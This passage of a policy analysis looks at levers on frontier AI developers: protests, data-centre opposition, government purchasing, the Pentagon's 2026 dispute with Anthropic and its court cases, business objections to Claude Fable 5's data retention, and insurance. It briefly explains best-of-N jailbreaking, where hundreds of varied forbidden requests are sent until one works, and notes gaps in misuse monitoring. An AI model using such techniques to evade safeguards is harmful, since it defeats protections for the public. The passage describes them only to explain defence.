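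However, the protesters were arguably pressing Congress for a rule on developers more than seeking a promise from the developers themselves. Irreplaceable wants federal legislation, and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill in September to pause advanced AI development temporarily. A walkout can help such a bill by showing legislators that voters care, even if OpenAI ignores the protest.

Executives have also partly agreed with the protesters. Irreplaceable's website quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing "We must slow the pace" of improvement in AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one, but only if all the leading developers stopped together and could verify that the others had stopped. No developer has promised to stop first. More protests might persuade executives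 to repeat that they would support a joint pause, but the companies and governments involved lack an agreement and a way to check it.

### Blocking data centres

Campaigners have had much more success in blocking data centres. Frontier developers need data centres to house the thousands of chips that train and run their models, and building one usually requires permission from a local authority. Residents often object to the noise, the water use and the effect on their electricity bills. A sign outside OpenAI's office on 20 October read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

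Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this local opposition, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion blocked or delayed in the following three months. Delayed projects may still go ahead, and opposition may not be the only reason for the delays.

In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer then pursued the project without making the site part of the city. In October Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another nearby. Local opposition can divert construction to another site, so stopping a data centre in one town reduces AI development only if the company can't build it somewhere else.

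These campaigns work better than protests outside an office because a council can legally refuse permission. Residents only have to persuade their own representatives, who have more reason than OpenAI to listen.

Local opponents of data centres usually make demands that have little to do with severe risks from AI. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centres would not raise local people's bills. That could fully satisfy many residents without making any model safer. Local opposition could slow frontier development if it became strong enough to limit the total supply of computing, but a developer might respond by cutting back on serving customers and keep training new models.

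### Choosing a better demand

A good demand would be modest enough for a company to accept, easy for outsiders to check and relevant to severe risks. The table compares some possible demands. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Demand | Cost to the developer | How outsiders could check | Relevance to severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report on release day | Staff time | Compare two dates | Moderate |
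| Publish a whistleblowing policy | Very low | Read it | Indirect |
| Finish outside tests before wide internal use | Days or weeks of delay | Ask the testers | High |
| Have outsiders audit the security of model weights | Moderate, more if they find problems | Read the auditor's verdict | High |
| Pause alone at a danger threshold | Possibly enormous | Only with access to the company | Very high |
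| Freeze frontier development | Enormous | Inspect data centres | Very high |

A whistleblowing policy is the easiest of these commitments to win. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published one by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so campaigners could ask the other seven companies to do the same. The policy would not reduce any danger by itself, but employees who can safely speak up make it harder for a company to break its other promises in secret. The company would also have to follow the policy. Reviewers found that several companies, including OpenAI, had treated whistleblowers worse than their policies suggested.

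Testing before wide internal use is probably the best thing for people worried about losing control of AI to demand, since a model can do harm before anyone can buy it. OpenAI is the only company in the index that has disclosed how its outside tests relate to internal use, and it finished those tests after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. A campaign could ask each developer to name its outside testers, give them a fixed number of days with every new frontier model before most employees can use it, and let them publish the dates.

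An audit of how well a company protects its model weights is also promising, since security was the White House commitment that companies showed the least evidence of meeting. The auditor could report only whether the company met a named standard, so the company would not have to publish details that might help a thief.

Both demands would take a developer some time and money, so a campaign would still need to be strong enough to make refusing worse for the company than agreeing. But they would be much less of a burden than a pause, and campaigners would find out sooner if a company broke its word. The testers would know as soon as the next model reached employees before they had tested it, but outsiders may learn that a promise to pause was empty only after the company has reached the threshold and carried on.

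## Government purchasing

A government department can make safety measures a condition of a contract, while a campaign can only ask for them in public. An AI company that promises a department outside testing of its models and then skips the tests can lose the contract. Governments also buy so much that their conditions sometimes change the products companies sell to other customers. But a government can use the same power to weaken safeguards. In 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop restrictions on how the military could use Claude.

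### From a preference to a market-wide requirement

A tax agency that wants a chatbot tested by outsiders before release could begin by giving tested models five extra points when it scores bids. Testing is optional at this stage, but five points can decide between bids that would otherwise score 84 and 82. Companies that expect close contests will start having their models tested. Once most of them do, the agency can require testing without running short of suppliers, and reject an untested model however good it is.

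The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman argues in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) that the extra points are often more powerful at first than a minimum condition, because they change what companies do before anyone announces a requirement.

Other agencies may then copy the condition, or officials may put it into a standard clause for every federal contract of that kind. If the clause includes a flow-down, the main contractor must impose the condition on its suppliers. Contractors have a reason to do this even without a flow-down, because they certify to the government that they have met its terms and can face penalties under the False Claims Act if a supplier's failure makes that certification false. A developer whose model is part of another company's product may therefore have to meet the government's terms without signing a government contract.

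Private customers benefit from a government's purchasing condition only if the company changes the product it sells to everyone. For example, a company that expects $50 million in profit from government work will meet the condition in all its products if doing so costs $20 million and making a separate version for the government costs $30 million. If changing all its products costs $200 million, it will make the separate version, and private customers will gain nothing. If each option costs more than $50 million, it will give up the government's business.

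When governments buy AI, conditions on security and testing are more likely to help the public than conditions on use. Rules on how customers may use a model are just text, so a developer can easily offer different rules to each customer. Anthropic, for example, already sells national security agencies dedicated models called Claude Gov, which have fewer restrictions than its commercial models. But when a developer guards a model's weights against theft, it reduces the danger to everyone.

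### Accessible software, cloud security and airbags

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires American federal agencies to buy software and electronics that people with disabilities can use. Sellers had to document how well their products met the standard, and other public bodies and large companies began asking for the same documents. According to Tillipman, sellers found it cheaper to make their ordinary products accessible than to maintain a separate product line for federal agencies.

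Section 508 did not change the whole market, though. In 2025 the accessibility group WebAIM scanned a million home pages and found detectable failures on about 95 per cent. Most organisations with a website sell nothing to the federal government, so its purchasing rules give them no reason to improve. Disability lawsuits also pushed companies towards accessible products, so it is hard to say how much of the progress came from purchasing.

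FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking the security of cloud services, began in 2011 as guidance from the White House budget office. In practice, companies soon needed its approval to sell cloud services to federal agencies, and Congress wrote the programme into law in 2022. However, Amazon and Microsoft both built separate clouds for government customers, so some of the strictest protections covered only those customers.

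Suppliers can also resist purchasing rules. The Pentagon's cybersecurity rules for contractors grew out of a 2010 executive order, but industry objections narrowed and delayed them for years.

A much smaller purchase helped to make airbags seem practical. In the mid-1980s the General Services Administration, which buys cars for federal agencies, ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags, less than 0.1% of the cars Americans bought in a year. Carmakers had argued against compulsory airbags for more than a decade, but the order gave Ford a reason to build them and let the government observe them in use. By 1990 Chrysler was fitting driver's airbags as standard in its American-built cars.

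Regulation also pushed carmakers to adopt airbags. In 1984 the transport department required them to start fitting airbags or automatic seat belts from the 1987 model year, unless enough states made people wear ordinary belts. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags in all new cars by the late 1990s. The government's purchase probably did more to show that airbags could work than to create a market for them. A government could similarly pay for an expensive AI safeguard that developers call impractical, such as much stronger protection for model weights.

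### Green buildings in California

The best measurement of how public purchasing affects private buyers comes from construction. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied Californian cities that required new public buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, which gives a building points for features such as efficient use of energy and water. The cities in the main comparison did not require private developers to meet the standard, so any increase in private LEED buildings had to be an indirect effect.

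Simcoe and Toffel compared 26 cities that had adopted such a policy with 180 that had not, using data from 2001 to 2008. They matched the cities on population and on the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of how much residents cared about the environment. In cities with a policy, private developers registered 2.1 more buildings a year for LEED certification, an increase of about 30 per cent. The effect extended to neighbouring cities with no policy of their own, where private registrations were 12 per cent higher than in comparable cities elsewhere.

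A second test gave weaker results. Simcoe and Toffel looked at how registrations changed within the same cities after a policy began. Registrations rose both in the cities that adopted a policy and in neighbouring cities, but only the increase in neighbouring cities was statistically significant. Cities that adopt a green policy may also differ from other cities in ways that population and Prius ownership do not reflect. In addition, a LEED registration records a developer's plans for a building, not the energy it saves.

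The study suggests that the policies worked mainly by creating a supply of experts. Private developers were reluctant to plan green buildings while few local architects and contractors knew the standard, and architects had little reason to learn it while few developers wanted it. City governments guaranteed some demand, which gave architects a reason to learn the standard. Cities with a policy gained about nine more LEED-accredited professionals a year than similar cities without one. If the policies had worked by making people aware of LEED, they should have had more effect in places with more environmentally minded residents, but they did not.

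Few organisations can check a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and they may have little reason to hire more staff until somebody pays for the checks. If governments required these checks when buying AI, private buyers could later hire the same testers.

However, Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their results to markets where the government buys little or where buyers gain few direct benefits. Government accounted for about a quarter of American spending on building maintenance and repair, far more than its share of spending on frontier AI. Owners of green buildings could also charge 3 to 5 per cent more rent, but a bank that uses a model with well-guarded weights cannot charge its customers more for it.

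### The voluntary tests of June 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release. A developer may ask whether a model is a "covered frontier model" and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer helps choose those partners, who are meant to use their early access to protect power grids and other critical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

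The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test and an undisclosed threshold. The label is a warning that a model is powerful enough to need special handling and does not certify that the model is safe.

The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Technology leaders had objected to an earlier draft mainly over this issue, which led the White House to cancel a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start. The version Trump signed twelve days later cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30.

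OpenAI said within days that it would take part, and Anthropic called the order an important step. Tillipman attributes these responses partly to purchasing, since the big developers all want federal business and had just seen what happened to Anthropic when it defied the Pentagon. But they also had other reasons to agree, because companies that take part can influence terms that officials have not yet written, and a voluntary scheme gives them an argument against a compulsory one.

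Tillipman describes three ways in which purchasing could make the tests compulsory in practice:

- Congress could tell agencies to buy only from developers that take part, much as Section 508 told them to buy accessible software.
- The president could issue another order, which the budget office and purchasing officials would turn into standard contract terms.
- Individual agencies could favour developers that take part when they score bids or judge whether a company is a reliable supplier.

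Individual agencies could start favouring these developers without any new law or government-wide rule. Outsiders would also find this change the hardest to notice, because the preference would be spread across thousands of separate purchases.

A compulsory version would help most against misuse. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, 30 days gives defenders a chance to fix some of them before criminals get the same model. A compulsory version would help less against loss of control, because the developer's own staff may already have been using the model for months. The order also gives the government no power to stop a release, and a developer that sold nothing to federal agencies or their contractors could ignore a purchasing condition.

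### "Unbiased AI" and California's certifications

Another set of federal AI conditions has already gone from a presidential order to binding contract terms. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that tells agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and stay politically neutral unless a user asks otherwise. In December the budget office told agencies how to write these requirements into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

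The Department of Energy then wrote a clause that covers subcontractors at every level. Suppliers must comply to win a contract and get paid, and a supplier that doesn't may lose the contract, according to Tillipman. All this took less than a year, so an administration that wanted conditions on model security could probably introduce them just as quickly.

But a security condition would be much easier to check fairly than the "unbiased AI" clause. An inspector can check whether a company requires two people to approve access to model weights. People disagree about whether an answer on immigration is neutral, so officials could enforce that clause strictly against a company they disliked and be lenient with others.

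California has also used its purchasing power. In 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to write guidelines for buying generative AI, and the state now asks bidders to disclose any plans to use it. In March 2026 he told officials to design certifications in which AI suppliers would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. That order asked for recommendations within 120 days and did not itself impose new duties on suppliers. The certifications would mainly cover AI products' effects on the public, rather than how developers handle unreleased models.

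Newsom's 2026 order also directs California to make its own assessment when the federal government labels a company a supply chain risk. The state could then keep buying from a company that federal agencies have excluded. Newsom signed the order about a month after the Pentagon applied that label to Anthropic.

### What Anthropic refused to allow

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

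For a long time the Pentagon did not treat the restrictions as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, when the two discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing.

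Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and kill people without human control. Anthropic also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law, not a software company, should decide how the military fights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told officials in December 2025 that the officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. An officer might not have time for that call during an attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think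 tank aligned with Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of vital military technology keeping control over lawful uses.

A company should be free to refuse to sell its product for a purpose it considers dangerous, and a government that dislikes the terms can buy from someone else. But if all the frontier developers refused together, a few executives would be limiting what an elected government could do. That was not the situation in February 2026. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

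### From a contract dispute to a ban

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and stop other agencies and military contractors from working with it. As an alternative, Hegseth mentioned using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential.

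Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next day Trump banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition for those that depended on them. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as answering customers' emails.

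Customers reacted before any court ruled. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. But the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model after delivering it. The Pentagon would have to test and approve any replacement model. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, and argued instead that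 it could not trust Anthropic.

Michael's emails also weakened the case. On 4 March, the day after the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a national security risk, he wrote to Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here".

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The cases concerned different measures, so the company could win one and lose the other.

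| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Measures challenged | The government-wide ban, the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and a label under a 2010 law | A label under a 2018 law |
| First ruling | Blocked on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Illegal, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. Lin also found that the 2010 law covers sabotage by an adversary and gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude or accept Anthropic's terms.

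The Washington court deferred much more to the Pentagon's judgement. In April it declined to suspend the label, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The judges considered one company's financial loss less serious than a court managing the military's supply of AI during a war. In September the majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority also found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the use of Claude in its systems as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

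On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argued the decision leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse points out that in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the president's side.

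Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems, including those that contractors run for it, but do not let it forbid contractors to use Claude for anything else. The effect may be wider in practice. After the September decision, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious contractor may find this easier than proving that it never uses Claude for its military work.

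The pressure did not change Anthropic's position by the February deadline, but the Pentagon found other suppliers, including OpenAI. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. When a single developer refuses a large buyer's demand to loosen its restrictions, it may therefore fail to prevent the use it objects to, because the buyer can choose a less restrictive rival.

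Anthropic had some bargaining power, because the government still wanted its best model. In April, while the Pentagon's label was in force, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that was especially good at cybersecurity. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, according to news reports that Judge Lin cites.

### How much the government's money matters

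The Pentagon's direct spending on Claude was small. Its agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, an average of at most $100 million a year. Anthropic's revenue ran at about $32.6 billion a year in the first half of 2026, so losing the agreement would have cost it at most about 0.3 per cent of its revenue. That loss is about the same size as the losses from small consumer boycotts, which developers can ignore.

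The threat to Anthropic's business with other customers was much larger. The company told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most it could earn in a year from the Pentagon agreement, and about 6 per cent of its revenue. Anthropic had an incentive to give a high estimate, but the government offered no evidence against it.

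Most of the government's financial power over Anthropic therefore came from influencing what other companies bought. Judge Lin found the broadest use of that power illegal. If other courts agree, a government that relies only on its own purchases will have modest influence over the largest developers. It can still offer them security clearances, information about foreign hackers and a reputation for being trustworthy enough for secret work, which they cannot easily buy. It will have more influence over smaller developers, which may get a large share of their revenue from public contracts.

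Influence is useful only if officials know what to ask for. Most agencies lack the staff and equipment to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, so they rely on others' assessments. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could provide these. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, and had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. But about a week after Trump signed the June order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites.

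Some secrecy is necessary, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and a published list of attack methods would help attackers. But the NSA's threshold for a covered model is secret too. If agencies start to prefer developers that take part in the tests, a company could lose business because of a standard it has never seen and cannot easily challenge. Journalists and researchers also could not tell whether the tests had become too lenient.

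Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish the general method and approve independent testers, while the NSA supplies secret details about threats. The published method would also give private buyers a standard to copy into their own contracts, as large companies did with the accessibility documents. CAISI would need more money and a firmer legal basis from Congress to do this.

The quality of a published standard would still depend on the government that writes it. Within six months in 2026, the same administration demanded fewer restrictions on military AI and invited developers to submit their models for testing. A new president can change policy just as abruptly. The Biden administration issued guidance on buying AI responsibly in the autumn of 2024, and the Trump administration replaced it the following April. A developer that had hired staff to meet the old guidance could have found that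 meeting it no longer won any contracts.

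## Business customers, insurers and investors

Large private organisations lack a government's legal powers, but they can bargain with AI developers in ways individual subscribers cannot. A bank that spends millions of dollars a year on AI has lawyers to negotiate the contract and security staff to question the supplier, and it can refuse to sign without an audit. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) counted more than 1,000 Anthropic customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year. Insurers and investors also employ experts, and they can lose money when a company they insure or invest in causes an accident.

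All three groups mostly use this leverage to protect themselves. Sometimes that protects the public too, but in 2026 some businesses refused a new Anthropic model because of a measure meant to catch misuse.

### The case for governing AI through markets

Tomei and colleagues start from the observation that many companies are reluctant to adopt AI. A company that cannot tell how often a system will fail, or what a failure will cost, may put off buying it. Some AI suppliers have resorted to offering unlimited indemnities to keep up sales, promising to cover whatever the customer loses.

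Tomei and colleagues want insurers, auditors, purchasing departments and investors to reduce this uncertainty. For that, developers would have to disclose the same facts in the same form, so that outsiders could compare them. These facts would include how a developer collects data, how it wants its models to behave and how it tests them against attack.

In their formula, the value of an AI investment is its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, which shows why a buyer might pay for this information. Suppose a hospital expects a $10 million return from an AI system and the penalty is $6 million, so the system is worth $4 million to the hospital. If an audit showed that the system was more predictable than the hospital had thought and halved the penalty to $3 million, the value would rise to $7 million. The hospital should therefore be willing to pay up to $3 million for the audit.

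This is a good reason to expect audits of the product the hospital uses. But an audit of how well the developer guards its unreleased models would hardly change the hospital's penalty, so the hospital would pay almost nothing for it. Tomei and colleagues also point out that the penalty is small when people are excited about AI. Buyers therefore care least about risk during a boom, when developers are likely to be moving fastest.

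### What businesses ask of AI suppliers

Large companies usually send a new supplier a security questionnaire and ask for evidence from an outside auditor. The table lists some common requests to AI suppliers. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Request | What the customer gets | Relevance to severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit, often a "SOC 2" report | Evidence that the supplier protects customers' data | Indirect, as some of the same controls may protect model weights |
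| ISO 42001 certificate | Evidence that the supplier has a system for managing AI risks | Indirect |
| Data terms | Limits on storing customers' data or training models on it | None, and they can hinder monitoring for misuse |
| Copyright indemnity | Protection if someone sues over the model's output | None |

ISO 42001, an international standard from December 2023, comes closest to addressing severe risk. An auditor checks that a company has identified its AI risks, assigned responsibility for them and reviewed its own progress. Anthropic was certified in January 2025. But the standard sets no level of danger above which a company must not release a model, so certification is not evidence that a company's models are safe.

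Businesses also press developers on price. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, the chief executive of the household technology company Mill, calling the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Developers respond to what businesses want. Constantin's *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic introduced a feature that helps a company keep its own secrets by letting its security team inspect every prompt before Claude processes it.

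A customer could ask about severe risk without any technical knowledge. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking who inside a company can stop a release and which outsider checks the decision. It recommends accepting only an answer that includes a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and either a case where the company used or tested its ability to stop a release or an admission that it has done neither. One bank would gain little from asking, but a developer could give every customer the same answer, so an association of banks could ask on behalf of its members.

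### Why businesses refused Claude Fable 5

Many businesses had "zero data retention" terms with Anthropic, under which the company did not keep their prompts or Claude's answers. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic made an exception for its most capable models, including Fable 5, and began keeping this material for 30 days.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. Software that checks each request and then discards it may miss the pattern. Stored records also help reveal long espionage campaigns and the use of stolen passwords.

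Anthropic's staff could not normally read the stored conversations. A few approved reviewers could in certain cases, such as when automated systems flagged something, and a log recorded each access. But Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years, according to Hale (2026) in *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*.

This was a serious problem for companies that hold other people's confidential information. A law firm must control who sees its clients' documents, and a bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its customers and change its contracts. Microsoft stopped its employees from using Fable 5 in its internal version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but let them keep using other Claude models (Kanchwala, *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which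 runs AI reasoning tests, declined to test Fable 5 because it did not want to expose its private questions. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use the model.

So customers did penalise a safety measure, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much it cost the company. Soon after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers, according to Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. Any sales lost while the models were off had nothing to do with data retention. Customers like Microsoft could also keep paying for other Claude models. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's filing for its share sale discusses Fable's retention issues, but lists them as only one of several possible reasons for a weak third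 quarter.

Competition made the measure harder to keep. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that retaining data would be unpopular and could hurt its business if rivals did not do the same. OpenAI instead used zero data retention as a selling point, promising it to approved business customers even on its most capable models, and announced a different system for detecting misuse.

Anthropic changed its policy on 1 September, twelve weeks after the policy took effect. Under the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software still checks for signs of misuse, but it sends any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

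According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), more than 100 customers helped to design the system, including members of a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Anthropic says businesses generally understood why it wanted to monitor for misuse, but had concerns about where the data would be kept, who would review it and whether the monitoring would meet their regulators' standards. Help Net Security cautions in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that these customers were a self-selected group of large buyers, so smaller businesses may have had other concerns.

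The compromise could work well against stolen passwords, because the customer is a victim and knows what its employees should be doing. It is weaker when the customer itself is misusing the model, because the warning goes to the customer. When Anthropic announced the system, it had not explained how its software would read data that its staff supposedly could not see, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its design.

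Anthropic's temporary arrangement gave up more safety. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero retention until the new system was ready. Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026) that the system entered public beta on 24 November. For up to twelve weeks, Anthropic therefore lacked the stored records for these customers that it had said effective detection required.

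Enforcing its terms could also cost Anthropic a lot of money. Customers it flagged for breaking its usage policies or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), so at that rate these customers would bring in roughly $850 million to $1.2 billion a quarter. Some of them may have done nothing dangerous, since a company can break commercial terms just by reselling access.

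### How fire insurers made buildings safer

An insurer bases its premium on the claims it expects to pay. If a factory has a 2 per cent chance each year of a $1 million fire, expected claims are $20,000 a year. Sprinklers that cut the chance to 0.5 per cent would save the insurer $15,000 a year. If the insurer passes on this saving and the sprinklers cost $10,000 a year, the owner will install them. The insurer can also refuse to cover a factory without sprinklers, or exclude fires with particular causes.

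Insurers do not always reward precautions. In the 1830s Zachariah Allen, a mill owner in Rhode Island, made a mill safer against fire and asked for a lower premium, but the insurer refused. In 1835 he and other mill owners founded their own insurance company, which accepted only well-protected mills and inspected them.

Electricity then brought a new danger that few insurers understood. In 1893 insurers sent William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to examine the wiring at the world's fair in Chicago. The next year Merrill used insurers' money to open a testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories in 1901. It wrote standards, tested products against them and let manufacturers put its label on those that passed. Shoppers who knew nothing about wiring could look for the label. Many local authorities eventually required tested products, so law also helped to spread the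 standards.

Fire insurers had several advantages that AI insurers lack. Fires were common enough for insurers to learn which precautions worked, and engineers could test a cable by overheating it. A fire also did most of its damage to the insured building, so the owner and the insurer both wanted to prevent it.

Tomei and colleagues offer two more recent examples. Insurers that cover cyberattacks charge companies less if they have good security and refuse to cover those with too little. Some owners of commercial buildings have responded to rising premiums by installing new roofs, but others have agreed to pay more of any loss themselves, which lowers the premium without making the building safer.

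### AI exclusions and new AI policies

Many insurers have responded to AI by refusing to cover it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest one removes injuries and property damage arising from generative AI from a business's general liability coverage. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for some of its policies that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG and Great American also asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, though AIG said in November 2025 that it had no plans to use them yet.

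An insurance exclusion can encourage caution, because a company without cover has to pay for its own accidents. But it also removes the insurer's reason to inspect the company or suggest improvements. The businesses that lose cover are mostly users of AI, such as a shop with a chatbot, and they have little influence over how OpenAI trains its models.

Insurers especially fear that thousands of customers will make claims at once. An insurer might cover 10,000 businesses for $1 million each, when each business has a 1 per cent chance of an AI failure each year. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $100 million. If all the businesses use the same model and fail together, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes $10 billion in the year of the failure. The Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted dozens of insurers because so many customers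 made claims at once.

Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds as a partial answer. Investors in these bonds earn interest, but if a specified disaster occurs, they lose their money and the insurer uses it to pay claims. AI disasters are hard to specify in advance, though, and a bond may pay the insurer nothing if the real event does not fit the description.

A few insurers sell cover for AI. In 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing policies from Armilla, a company that assesses an AI system before covering losses from its poor performance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that cites Underwriters Laboratories as a model, has written a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 and links insurance to it. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, obtained one of these policies in early 2026.

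AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that companies sell. It includes safeguards against catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, which makes it more relevant to severe risk than most business contracts. But it does not govern how a frontier developer trains a model or uses it internally before release.

### Losses larger than the company

Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent harm only up to the value of its assets. For example, if a developer with $100 billion in assets had a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $10 billion a year. The developer could lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss would be $1 billion a year.

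Suppose a safety measure would halve the chance of the accident and cost $3 billion a year. It would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, so for society it would be well worth the cost. But it would save the developer only $500 million a year, so a developer that cared only about money would not adopt it.

Insurance does little to fix this when the cover is small. If the developer has $500 million of cover, the insurer expects to pay $5 million a year for this accident, and the safety measure would save it $2.5 million of that. The insurer would not offer a discount larger than its saving, so the discount would offset very little of the measure's $3 billion cost.

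Actual insurance cover for AI risks seems to be small. Press reports in October 2025 put OpenAI's cover for new AI risks at up to $300 million, though one person familiar with it said the true figure was much lower. By comparison, California's definition of a catastrophic risk sets the threshold for property damage at $1 billion.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a different reward for safety. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that volunteered and met a high standard. In return, people could not sue a certified developer for harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. This would give developers a reason to accept outside checks even if no buyer asked for them.

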